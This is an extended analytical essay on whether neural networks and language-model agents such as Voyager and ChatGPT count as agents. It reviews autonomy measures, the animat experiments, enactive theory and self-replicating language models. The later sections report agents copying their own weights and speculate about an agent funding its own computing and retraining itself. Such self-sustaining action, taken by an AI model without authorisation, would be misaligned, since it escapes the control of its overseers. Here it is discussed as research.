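Suppose S and E are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A relay follows the rule S′ = E. E alone determines S′, so the relay scores 0 bits. Another unit follows the rule S′ = S XOR E, so it keeps its state when E is 0 and flips it when E is 1. Someone who knows only E can't predict S′ better than chance, but someone who also knows S can predict it exactly. The XOR unit therefore scores 1 bit, the most a two-state unit can score.

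| Unit | Rule | Uncertainty knowing E | Uncertainty knowing E and S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | S′ = E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR unit | S′ = S XOR E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory cell | S′ = S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin | S′ is random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coin shows why the formula needs both terms. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) distinguishes non-heteronomy, which means that the environment doesn't determine the system, from self-determination. The coin is non-heteronomous, but it isn't self-determining, because its own past doesn't determine it either.

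The XOR unit scores 1 bit, but so does the environment if we exchange S and E in the formula, so the score doesn't measure how much of the next state is due to the unit rather than the environment. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives XOR as the standard example of a case where neither the system nor the environment alone predicts much about the next state, because they determine it jointly.

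The score also depends on how much of the environment's past we take into account. Consider a thermostat that turns its heater on when the room is cold, turns it off when the room is warm, and leaves it unchanged in between. Suppose each reading is equally likely to be cold, warm or in between, and is independent of the others. Someone who knows only the latest reading is uncertain about the heater when that reading is in between, which happens a third of the time, so the thermostat scores 1/3 of a bit. Someone who knows the last two readings is uncertain only if both were in between, so the score falls to 1/9. With four readings it is 1/81. The thermostat's apparent contribution was its memory of earlier temperatures. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a research report on the measure, likewise describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

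The XOR unit still scores a full bit however many past inputs we know. From those inputs we can work out how many times it has flipped, but not its starting value, so its independence depends entirely on a value that something else may have set.

A high score therefore doesn't show that a system is an agent. The formula counts any influence of a system's past on its future, whether or not that influence serves a purpose or affects how things go for the system. The memory cell gets the maximum score because it never does anything, and a light switch that nobody touches would score the same.

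### Whether a transcript is part of the system

For a language model with frozen weights, the score depends on where we draw the boundary between the system and its environment. If the system is the network and the environment is all the text it has to continue, including the text it has just written, the score is 0 because the text fixes the probabilities of the next token. Programs often store activations from earlier steps to save time, but they could recompute these from the text. If the program draws the token at random, the draw is like the coin in the table.

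Now suppose the transcript counts as part of the system, and only the user's messages are environment. A user asks for a number from 1 to 8, and the model produces each with equal probability, then later has to use the number again. The number is in the transcript but can't be inferred from the user's messages, so the system's own state contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which are random noise that the transcript preserved. If the program always takes the most probable token instead, the user's messages determine the whole conversation, and the score over the full history returns to 0.

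We still have good reason to include the transcript. Ay and colleagues observe that their measure works well when a system can't influence its environment, but that we should leave the environment out of the calculation when the system fully controls it. A model that writes a long answer without interruption produces most of what it reads, so treating that text as environment would subtract the model's own contribution. The same reasoning supports counting Voyager's skill library as part of Voyager.

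Some researchers use such measures to find the boundary between a system and its environment. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes work by Krakauer and colleagues that defines this boundary by how well a candidate system's current state predicts its later states. It also describes a method by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who scramble the correlations between system and environment to distinguish information that plays a causal role from information that is only correlated. They conjecture that autonomous agents will generally have a lot of information that plays a causal role.

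### Networks that behave alike

None of the calculations so far includes a network's wiring. Larissa Albantakis has studied whether wiring matters by evolving "animats", simulated creatures controlled by small neural networks. Each unit is a logic gate that is either on or off, and mutations change both the connections and what each gate does.

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes an animat that moves sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. The blocks fall one at a time, moving left or right as they fall. The animat has at most two sensors and two motor units, with up to four hidden units connecting them. Fifty populations began with no connections and evolved for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. Six of the 13 had recurrent connections, and the other seven had only feedforward ones. Albantakis points out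 that the goal all 13 seem to an observer to have, catching small blocks, is the selection rule she programmed. Whether the goal means anything for the animat depends on the animat's internal causes.

A later paper, *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021), compared more networks and many more measures. Albantakis rewarded animats for following a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the easiest condition, each symbol always had the same meaning, and all 50 evolutionary runs produced animats that completed every path. In the second, the program set the meanings of two symbols anew in each trial, so an animat had to discover and remember them or find some slower way to cope. There, 31 of 50 runs produced animats that completed every path. The hardest condition used four symbols, and 16 of 50 runs did so.

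Albantakis compared these 97 successful animats. All of them had at least one hidden unit that fed back to itself, so none was strictly feedforward. The important difference was whether two or more hidden units influenced one another in a loop. Animats with and without such loops evolved in all three conditions.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loop (structural) | Largest group of units in which each can influence every other | From one unit to four |
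| Conditional score (informational) | Uncertainty about the network's state after the last four inputs are known | About 0 bits in the easiest condition and 1 bit in the others, with little variation between animats |
| Causal version of that score | The same, after setting the units to every possible state | Varies widely within each condition |
| Hidden units' share of causes | How far hidden units, as opposed to sensors, directly caused each movement | Varies widely, with no correlation to the other autonomy measures |
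| Integrated information (causal) | How far a group of units forms a single whole | 0 unless hidden units form a loop |

The informational score depended much more on the task than on the animat. The extra bit in the harder conditions was probably the remembered meaning of a turn symbol. Albantakis notes that this bit might disappear if the measure included more past inputs, as the thermostat's contribution did. But she thinks it would be wrong to discount memory altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

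The causal version gave different results, although its correlation with the informational score was fairly high, at 0.70. An informational measure uses only the states that occur while the animat performs its task, so a memory cell that stays at 0 throughout scores zero because its state never varies. But if an experimenter sets the cell to 0 and to 1, it keeps whichever value it gets. The causal version therefore counts a full bit of self-determination, even though the animat never used it in the task.

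Even the causal measures give conflicting results. In one animat from the easiest condition, hidden units contributed a lot to its movements, although its integrated information was zero. Another had a middling causal score, but its hidden units contributed little to its behaviour. A network can evidently determine much of its own internal state without using that state to determine its behaviour, so no single number in the table is enough to judge how autonomous an animat is.

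### One system or many switches

Integrated information, written Φ, comes from Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, but Farnsworth (2018) points out in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* that one can use it to measure how unified a system is without accepting that theory. Roughly, the calculation starts with how much the system's present state constrains its possible previous and next states. It then removes the influence of one part of the system on the rest and measures how much of that constraint is lost. Φ is the smallest loss found after trying every such cut.

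If units A and B copy each other, cutting either connection removes an influence, so Φ is above zero. If B copies A but A responds only to outside signals, B has no influence on A, so a cut from B to A removes nothing and Φ is zero. Every feedforward network can be cut in this way, so its Φ is also zero. Albantakis concludes that the feedforward animat is only a cascade of switches, whereas the recurrent one contains a causally autonomous entity.

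Awkwardly, this conclusion depends on wiring that behaviour doesn't reveal. For any fixed number of steps, an engineer could replace a recurrent network with a feedforward one that has a separate copy of the units for each step. The outputs would be the same for every input, but Φ would drop to zero. Albantakis accepts this. She says that a feedforward network with enough units and time could in principle solve any task, and later that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. Recurrence may still be the more efficient solution. In a harder block-catching task that required more memory, the animats evolved higher Φ.

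A hidden difference can matter to agency when it affects what would have happened in other circumstances. A woman who waves to a friend would have kept her hand down if the friend had not appeared, whereas a magnetic pulse would have raised it anyway. The recurrent network and its feedforward copy would do the same thing in all such circumstances, so a defender of Φ needs some other reason to think that the loop makes one of them an agent. Being a unified whole is a reason only for those who already think agency requires it.

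Φ is meant to describe physical causes, which raises a further problem for networks simulated on ordinary computers. Albantakis treats her simulated networks as approximations of physical ones. But the physical connections in a computer are those of its processor and memory, and they stay the same whether the program simulates a recurrent network or a feedforward one. If Φ is taken literally, it would have to be calculated for the chips rather than the simulated network.

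### Systems that change their own rules

Neither bits nor Φ measure whether a system has a goal. Farnsworth argues that agency requires one, along with organisational closure, in which the interactions among a system's parts produce the form of the whole, as in a whirlpool. He thinks that only organisms have so far combined the two. He also sets out five conditions for agency:

1. There is a definite entity that could be the agent.
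2. It has workable alternatives to select from.
3. Nothing prevents it from carrying out at least two of them.
4. A non-random process inside it generates its "will", his term for the immediate cause of an agent's action.
5. In similar circumstances it could act differently, if that process generated a different will.

Farnsworth treats agency as a matter of degree. He counts the levels of goal-directed control within a system and calls the total N. A star has an N of 0, because the balance between pressure and gravity keeps it stable without any internal standard. *E. coli* has an N of 1, because it acts on an internal standard, but one that evolution set. An organism that can adjust its own standards to serve a higher goal, as animals do when they learn, has an N of 2 or more. The bacterium's brief memory of food concentrations doesn't raise its N, because the memory fades without changing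 how the cell controls itself.

By that test, a transcript seems closer to the bacterium's memory than to learning, since it affects the model's replies without changing the weights. Voyager's stored code is closer to learning because it later becomes part of what controls the player. But Voyager would get an N of 2 only if its highest goal were internal in the way Farnsworth requires and its parts had the necessary closure. Farnsworth's examples of closure are nearly all living things.

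He suggests that integrated information might measure such independence. Antonopoulos and colleagues simulated 277 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and found integrated information above zero across a wide range of settings, which he cites as evidence that the calculation is feasible. But integrated information measures how integrated the worm's neurons are, not how many levels of goals the worm has.

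Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also ask whether a system can change its own rules, but they leave goals out. They distinguish three classes by how a system turns an input I into a response R, apart from random noise:

- **Class I:** R = αI. The system scales the input by a factor α that doesn't depend on it, and has no memory.
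- **Class II:** R = T[I]. The system transforms the input in a way that one can't reverse, and its internal state may carry a memory of earlier inputs, but the rule T is fixed.
- **Class III:** Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ], with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). The system's own responses alter the rule that it will apply to later inputs.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one example of each class. Their Class I example was a thermostatic switch, and their Class II example was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Their Class III example was a memristor with added feedback that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. When they fed in a regular wave, the switch responded instantly, the ideal memristor lagged by a constant amount, and the adaptive memristor's lag kept growing. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity also changed as they varied the wave's frequency, while the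 ideal memristor's settled to a constant level.

Kagan and colleagues do not commit to any one definition of agency, and they claim only that Class III processing is necessary for it. Such processing could hardly be sufficient, because an adaptive memristor adjusts itself but has no goal. Kagan and colleagues distinguish this kind of adaptation from learning, which involves a goal or reward.

Even as a necessary condition, the criterion has a problem, because the line between the classes depends partly on what we call a state and what we call a rule. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations. If we treat the sensitivity as part of the device's state, the device's rule never changes, which puts it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues treat the ideal memristor this way, saying that its resistance changes while its law stays fixed. Their simulated thermostat is also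 strange, since it is switched by a clock rather than by the temperature.

The paper doesn't test a neural network, although it lists recurrent networks in Class III. A recurrent network whose weights stay the same at every step seems to belong in Class II under the paper's definitions, unless its changing activations count as a changing rule. It is similarly unclear whether a language model's changing transcript counts as a changing rule. Determining whether the adaptation is the kind that matters for agency requires causal tests, which a later section describes.

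### Separating one's own effects from other changes

A system that acts changes what it will sense next. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied how a small recurrent network might come to distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't. The network has 192 units and fewer than 100,000 weights, and it predicts four wavy, noisy signals. In most of the experiments, its output, or "action", is added to one of the signals, so part of what it has to predict may be a result of its own action.

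Ye measures this with "agency gain", the error of a predictor that doesn't receive the action minus the error of an otherwise identical one that does. Under some assumptions, the gain approximates another conditional mutual information, I(O′; A | H), which is how much the action A reveals about the next observation O′ once the network's state H is known. Agency gain concerns a system's effect on what it senses, rather than the effect on itself that the XOR unit's score concerned.

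Ye concludes that four conditions together are enough for the network to separate its own effects from the rest of its world and represent them explicitly:

- **A persistent state.** The network's state never resets, and it settles into a stable pattern.
- **A causal loop.** The network's state determines its actions, which affect its later input. When Ye disconnected the action, such a network recovered 74.8 percent of its earlier prediction accuracy, compared with 57.2 percent for a control whose "actions" were noise with matching statistics.
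- **Feedback about action.** Without it, a simple readout of the network's state detected only 12.3 percent of the moments just after an action had stopped. One extra input, a running average of the size of recent actions, raised this to 56.5 percent.
- **Perception before action.** Training the network to predict before training its choice of actions raised detection to 66.3 percent. Training both at once gave between 21.5 and 60.5 percent, depending on the speed of learning.

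The jump from 12.3 to 56.5 percent is not very surprising, because a running average of recent actions is very nearly the information the readout was meant to detect. The result is interesting because the alternatives failed. Ye reports twelve failed hypotheses in all. Stronger actions improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points, a slowly fading memory of the network's state reached no more than 34 percent, and a more complex readout did worse than the simple one. These results suggest that a network's predictions can account for the effects of its own actions even if the network keeps no easily readable record of having acted.

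Ye relies most on a test of whether such a record lasts. Extra training taught the network and a control to encode whether they were currently acting, with accuracies of 95.3 and 91.9 percent. After that training stopped, the network still scored 94.9 percent, but the control fell to 53.9, close to chance. Ye infers that a network retains a representation of itself only while it is useful for prediction. But the weights were frozen during the test, so usefulness could not have been changing the network then. The large difference must come from what the earlier training had left behind or from the signals the two networks were receiving.

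Agency gain is a weaker measure of agency than its name suggests. Removing the extra input about recent actions left the gain almost unchanged, at about 81 percent of the uninformed predictor's error, so feedback about action matters for the explicit record but has little effect on the gain. The gain was even larger, 98.8 percent, when the actions were random and came from outside the network. Ye therefore adds a test that replaces the action with zero in the informed predictor's input. This multiplied the error by about 17 once the network had learned to choose actions, but had no effect before. However, Ye acknowledges that the untrained network's actions were already close to zero during this test, so replacing them could hardly have had an effect.

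Training a network directly to increase agency gain also backfired. Its actions became almost constant, so knowing them no longer helped prediction. The gain stayed high, averaging 84.1 percent over five runs, when the program instead tried four possible actions at each step and took the one on which the two predictors disagreed most.

Most of the other figures come from a single run, and Ye, an independent researcher, tested only small networks with simple signals. Attempts to extend the results to movement on a two-dimensional grid failed, as did an attempt to have the network detect another agent's actions. Ye defines agency as the capacity to influence one's observations through one's actions. A thermostat also has agency by that definition, because its heater warms the air that its sensor measures.

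## Whether an agent must keep itself in existence

Ye's definition counts the thermostat as an agent because it doesn't require anything to be at stake for the system. The thermostat is unharmed if it lets the room freeze, unlike a bacterium, which will starve if it swims away from food. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference separates agents from everything else, and they use it in a three-premise argument that existing neural networks are not agents.

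1. A system is an agent only if it has norms of its own, meaning standards by which things go well or badly for the system itself.
2. A system has norms of its own only if it must act to go on existing.
3. Neural networks do not have to act to go on existing, because people and machines outside them do the maintenance.

It follows that neural networks are not agents. Some defenders take "go on existing" in the second premise to mean staying alive. Others also count the survival of a habit or a personality, which makes the second premise easier to accept but the third harder.

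### Autopoiesis and the enactive definition

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis" for the way living things produce themselves. An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts, including its boundary, and those parts do the making. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how this works in a cell. Metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins work only after folding into the right shape, which requires the chemical conditions inside the cell to stay within narrow limits. The membrane and its pumps, which are made of fats and proteins, maintain those conditions. Each process constrains the others and depends on them, which Jaeger calls organisational closure. He uses the term more strictly than Farnsworth, who applies it to whirlpools. Whirlpools and candle flames organise themselves, but in Jaeger's view only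 organisms do work to build the constraints that keep them going.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this tradition into a definition of agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). They collected earlier definitions from robotics, computer science and biology and looked for what these had in common. Roughly, an agent in these definitions is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derived three conditions for agency from this.

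The individuality condition requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer doing so for it. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. But a cell makes the membrane that separates it from the water outside.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered two ways of measuring this and found that both fail in some cases. If an agent had to supply the energy for its actions, a bird gliding on the wind would not be acting. Statistical measures of influence, like those in the previous section, have trouble telling a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls. The two differ for only a split second, after which gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the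 system can change the terms of the interaction:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. In the third, the system sometimes changes some of the conditions, p, as the diver does by leaving solid ground and going into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as a state. The classes proposed by Kagan and colleagues had the same difficulty.

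Normativity requires these changes to serve a norm that comes from the system. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease begins in her own body, but it isn't an action, because it doesn't serve any norm of hers. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
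| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts concern particular interactions, so the kitten could still be an agent when it crawls towards its mother. The bacterium satisfies all three conditions, and in its case they depend on one another. Its metabolism produces the cell and its membrane. Sugar is good for the cell because this metabolism needs it, and some other chemicals are bad for the cell because they would damage the metabolism. The bacterium reaches more sugar by changing how often it tumbles, and the sugar keeps its metabolism going.

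Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network must also regulate its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because its metal strip would last just as well if removed from the device. Voyager doesn't seem to meet it either. If someone deleted its program, GPT-4 would keep running for other customers and the skill library would stay unchanged on disk.

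### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it lacks individuality, because its existence depends on people's work and not on its own activity. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. The input is a block of numbers passing through the network, the network is a set of operations, and the hardware is unaffected by what it processes, or by whether it processes anything.

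Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT lacks normativity because nothing it does puts its existence at risk and the error measure used in training came from outside. They see a symptom of this in language models, which can often find mistakes in an earlier answer when asked but don't notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker now because, as they also report, developers often build self-checking into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their case therefore has to rest on the absence of risk, since even a model that caught all its errors would lose nothing if it missed them.

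Barandiaran and Almendros give a mixed verdict on whether language models meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A language model starts only when it receives a prompt, and then it runs passively. But its output feeds back into its input, so it partly changes the conditions that determine what it does next, especially if it has the memory and tools of a language-model agent. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions. The comparison also works against them, because nobody doubts that he acts. It suggests that relying on external memory doesn't prevent agency, and that the other two conditions are what exclude a system like Voyager.

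Barandiaran and Almendros instead describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision, but it doesn't define its own identity or norms. Because people with purposes wrote the training texts, the model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour without having a purpose. They also call it a "library-that-talks". Its users partly imagine the other speaker, as people do when they fill in an absent friend's side of an imagined conversation. A chatbot's replies come from outside the user, but the user still treats them as coming from someone. Barandiaran and Almendros think that pairing a person with a model in this way can change human agency too. They use the word "midtended" for cases in which the model helps form a person's intention as well as carry it out.

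The description fits a chatbot better than Voyager, which plays without a human partner. Barandiaran and Almendros recognise that a language automaton can give itself commands and partly check the results. They regard this as the closest it comes to human agency, but still consider it automatic.

### Jaeger's large and small worlds

Jaeger defends the same conclusion more forcefully. He thinks the probability that a language model will ever achieve agency is "almost infinitesimally small", and would like to rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry". He argues from three differences between organisms and algorithms, the first of which is self-production.

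The second is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the enzymes that copy and read them, so the cell's code helps to build the machinery that reads it. In Jaeger's view, a program would have to produce its own hardware to be embodied in this way, so putting a neural network in a robot would not be enough. Engineers would still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

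The third difference is between small and large worlds, a distinction Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting state, a definite target and a finite set of possible steps between them. Jaeger thinks algorithms are confined to a small world made up of their code, data and computing environment. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they must work out what a problem is before they can solve it. He argues that no algorithm can do this in general. To search for a solution, it must first pick out the relevant features of the situation, but that is another search, which must itself be defined first. Organisms avoid this regress because their need to stay alive makes some things relevant to them. A bacterium, for example, has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients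 from toxins.

The bacterium is a poor example of life in a large world. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that, for the bacterium, the environment is only a quantity that rises and falls, with no spatial layout. Its receptors determine in advance which chemicals can affect it, so its world looks small in Jaeger's sense. Jaeger could reply that evolution solved the problem of relevance for the bacterium, but then training might solve it for a network.

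Jaeger also says that an algorithm has access to everything in its world. This is untrue of Voyager. Minecraft is a program with exact rules, but Voyager receives only short reports about the player's surroundings and has to discover where things are. A well-defined input format also doesn't guarantee a well-defined problem. An email consists of characters from a fixed set, but the request in it can still be very vague. The contrast between large and small worlds seems to be one of degree, so Jaeger's argument depends mostly on self-production.

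### Whether norms have to come from survival

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if a mind is a system for drawing inferences from representations, language models easily count as agents. A person who reads that it will rain infers that she should take an umbrella, and a language model can make the same inference. But Barandiaran and Almendros reply that not every output is an action, because an action has a purpose.

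The case of the tremor suggests that an action needs some goal or norm to guide it, but it doesn't show that the norm must originate in the system. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some human norms come from society. They require only that the individual adopts such a norm, succeeds or fails by it, and is affected by the result. The next section covers whether a network could do this with a goal its designers gave it.

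One objection to the second premise is that it assumes what it should prove. The common core that Barandiaran and colleagues found in earlier definitions mentions "certain goals or norms", and one of those definitions, by the computer scientist Randall Beer, allows the goals to be internal or external. Yet Barandiaran and colleagues' own normativity condition requires norms that the system generates or sustains from within. This requirement excludes most machines, and the survey of definitions doesn't support it. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, introduce a similar requirement by stipulation. They reserve "agential" for fully autonomous, self-producing systems, and call language-model agents "agentic" because such agents only give an impression of autonomy. These terms are clear, but choosing them can't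 establish that self-production is what makes something an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues, developing an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, claim that some things must be individuals without an observer's help. People decide what counts as one clock and what counts as part of it. If every agent depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that every agent must be an individual without an observer's help. The regress ends if some observers are individuals in their own right, and the things they single out could still be agents.

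A better defence is that an outcome seems to be good or bad for a system itself only if it affects whether the system continues to exist. Sugar is good for a bacterium, regardless of what any observer thinks, because the bacterium would fall apart without it. But needing something in order to continue isn't enough to give a system norms. A candle flame must keep melting wax to continue, yet hardly anyone would say that a draught is bad for the flame in the way that poison is bad for a cell. Defenders answer that a flame does not regulate its surroundings to counteract the danger. If they are right, regulation matters at least as much as need, and machines are often good at regulation.

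The second premise is also too strong if "existing" means staying alive. Suppose a doctor could make a woman immune to hunger, injury and ageing. She would no longer have to do anything to survive, but she would surely still be acting when she waved to a friend. The example also suggests that thermodynamic autonomy, one of Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria, is not strictly necessary for agency, since her body would no longer need to do work to maintain itself.

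Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, because they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* notes that their three conditions don't mention being alive, and examines whether the approach could count groups or combinations of people and machines as agents. The processes that maintain one another might be habits or patterns of brain activity. When these form a self-sustaining network, enactive philosophers call this sensorimotor autonomy. A habit persists because exercising it strengthens the disposition to exercise it again. Habits also support one another, and together they make up an identity that a person may protect even when doing so is bad for her body. Yin and Wu's *Generative models of living development* (2026) gives the example of a person who accepts hunger to keep a promise. The woman whom nothing could kill would still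 have friendships and projects that would lapse without her effort.

Once the second premise allows for habits, the third is no longer obviously true. A network with frozen weights can't form habits of this kind, because exercising a disposition doesn't change the weights that produce it. A network that kept learning could, because its behaviour would affect what it experienced, and its experience would train the weights behind its behaviour. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues described self-sustaining organisation in behaviour and neural activity as an almost unexplored line of research, and thought robots would be a good way to study it.

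Even a frozen language model can produce something similar in its transcript. If it starts to talk like a pirate, each line makes the next more likely to sound like a pirate too, so the style persists. But if the user asks for plain English, the style usually disappears, and nothing in the system works to restore it. The pattern sustains itself for a while without regulating anything, so it is more like the flame than a person's habits.

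### A battery, a simulated cell and a dish of neurons

An engineer might try to satisfy the second premise by making a robot's continued operation depend on its behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and would soon stop if it didn't. Yin and Wu warn that labelling a variable "energy" or "pain" does not make it matter to a machine. They would require the variable to help maintain the system's working organisation, constrain the system's actions in several domains, make the system vulnerable when something disturbs it, and be able to change through the system's own history.

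The vacuum cleaner does poorly by these criteria. Low charge affects little except when it docks, and a fixed threshold determines that. Running out of charge does no lasting harm either, because someone can put the robot back on the dock and it will work as before. A different robot might learn for itself how far it could safely travel, and might keep everything it had learned in memory that a power failure would erase, so it would have something to lose. It still wouldn't repair its own motors, but a bacterium doesn't make its own sugar either, so the defender needs to say how much of its own maintenance a system has to do.

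Researchers in artificial life try to build the whole organisation instead. Jaeger grants that they can imitate self-production on a computer. John von Neumann described patterns that reproduce themselves on a grid of simple cells, and later systems include programs that rewrite their own rules. But Jaeger thinks a simulated organism would be incomplete, partly because of a mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen and partly because a simulation doesn't make its own hardware.

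Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, repeat John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm does not leave anyone wet. Their main subject is consciousness, which they think depends on metabolism and self-organisation rather than on computation, though they allow that an artificial system might be conscious. The remark is less decisive about agency. Unlike a simulated storm, a simulated calculation is the real thing, because only the pattern of steps matters. Jaeger himself says that living things differ from other matter in their organisation and not in what they are made of, which makes life sound rather like a calculation. His best reply is that a real cell has to do work or fall apart, whereas someone can pause a simulated cell, save it and restart it a year later.

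Robots controlled by living neurons help to distinguish the role of living tissue from the role of organisation. In 2008, a team at the University of Reading led by Kevin Warwick used a culture of rat neurons, grown on an array of electrodes, to steer a small wheeled robot. Signals from the robot's sonar stimulated the neurons, and a computer translated their firing into commands for the wheels. The culture stayed in an incubator, linked to the robot by radio.

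Each of this robot's neurons is a self-producing cell, but the neurons received nutrients whether the robot avoided the wall or ran into it, so steering well did nothing to keep them alive. By the enactive definition, the robot as a whole therefore has the same defect as one with an ordinary chip, although it would have a much better claim to agency than Voyager if living tissue were what mattered. If the team had fed the culture only when the robot reached a feeding station, the same neurons would have produced behaviour that helped to sustain them, and the whole would have been much more like the bacterium. Whether a system meets the definition evidently depends on how it is organised, not on what it is made of, so the definition gives no reason to exclude silicon as such.

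A hospital patient on a drip also receives nutrients whatever she does, and she can still act, so being fed this way can't by itself rule out agency. The defender must again appeal to habits or patterns of neural activity, and a culture might conceivably have norms at that level. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that cultured neurons had controlled the paddle in a version of the video game Pong. The neurons received predictable stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed, and over time the rallies grew longer. One interpretation is that neural tissue tends to settle into activity that makes its input more predictable. That norm would come from the tissue, although the experimenters decided that missing the ball would violate it.

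### Language models that reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tests whether a language model can meet a different standard for being alive, the capacity for Darwinian evolution. To evolve, a system must produce offspring that differ slightly from it, pass on their differences, and vary in how well they reproduce. Other researchers have shown that a language-model agent can already copy the file that holds its weights, but the copies are exact, so selection has no differences to act on.

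Hintze therefore built a cycle around a computer program called the genome. A surrounding system, "the box", runs the genome, which trains a new, small language model to reproduce the genome's own text. The box then gives the new model the prompt "Let there be life!" and records its output. If the output is a working genome, the cycle begins again. The box chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the output sometimes contains errors, which serve as mutations.

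The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. The three samples contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. All the other offspring failed, because nearly any change breaks a program. One failed because it saved its model under a misspelled name that the box did not look for. To see whether harmless mutations could be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which computers ignore. One mutant changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

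In further experiments, selection improved the replicators but also lowered their mutation rates. Unlike an organism, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which would end its evolution. In a practical test, a pre-trained model with 0.6 billion weights trained its offspring on samples of its own output. The offspring inherited the genome almost exactly but only part of the parent's knowledge, and each copy took days of computing.

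One could object that such models aren't self-sustaining because the box does so much for them. Hintze replies that no organism builds itself from nothing. People need amino acids that their bodies can't make, and a virus takes its whole metabolism from its host. This is a good answer to the argument that language models can't be agents because they depend on people, since the enactive definition allows for dependence.

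But reproducing is different from maintaining oneself. A cell replaces its own parts while it lives, whereas the parent model in this experiment writes a text when the box prompts it, and its weights don't change. Reproduction also isn't necessary for agency, since mules are sterile and still act. The line of descent comes closer than any single model to needing to act to keep existing, because it ends if its members stop writing working genomes. However, the line doesn't regulate anything. When a mutant saved its model under the wrong name, nothing in the line detected the error or tried to correct it.

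Hintze thinks that large language models already come close to autopoiesis, because they write code and training data that developers use to train other language models. This is an overstatement, since people still decide what to train and pay for the computers. But a language-model agent could in principle earn money to pay for its computing time, repair its files and retrain itself when its performance fell. Such a system would have to act to keep existing, and it would still be a neural network with a program around it. So the third premise is true of today's networks mostly because of how people run them.

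## Whether trained or prompted goals can be the system's own

Suppose a company told a language-model agent to promote soap, and the agent earned the money for its own computing time by writing advertisements. The agent would have to act to keep running. A sceptic could grant that it had a lot at stake and still say that promoting soap was the company's goal, because a goal supplied by other people remains theirs, however well a machine pursues it. This objection doesn't depend on whether the machine has a metabolism or can repair itself.

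### Training, prompts and sub-goals

At least three things might count as Voyager's goals, and they have different sources. OpenAI chose GPT-4's training objective, the errors and rewards that shaped its weights. Wang and colleagues wrote the prompt, which gives the ultimate goal of discovering diverse things. GPT-4 proposed the sub-goal of the stone pickaxe during the game, as a step towards that ultimate goal.

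People use systems with trained or prompted goals largely because these systems form sub-goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless to most passengers if they had to specify every action needed to reach their destination. The passenger chooses only the destination, so when the car changes lanes, the decision is the car's in the weak sense that nobody else made it.

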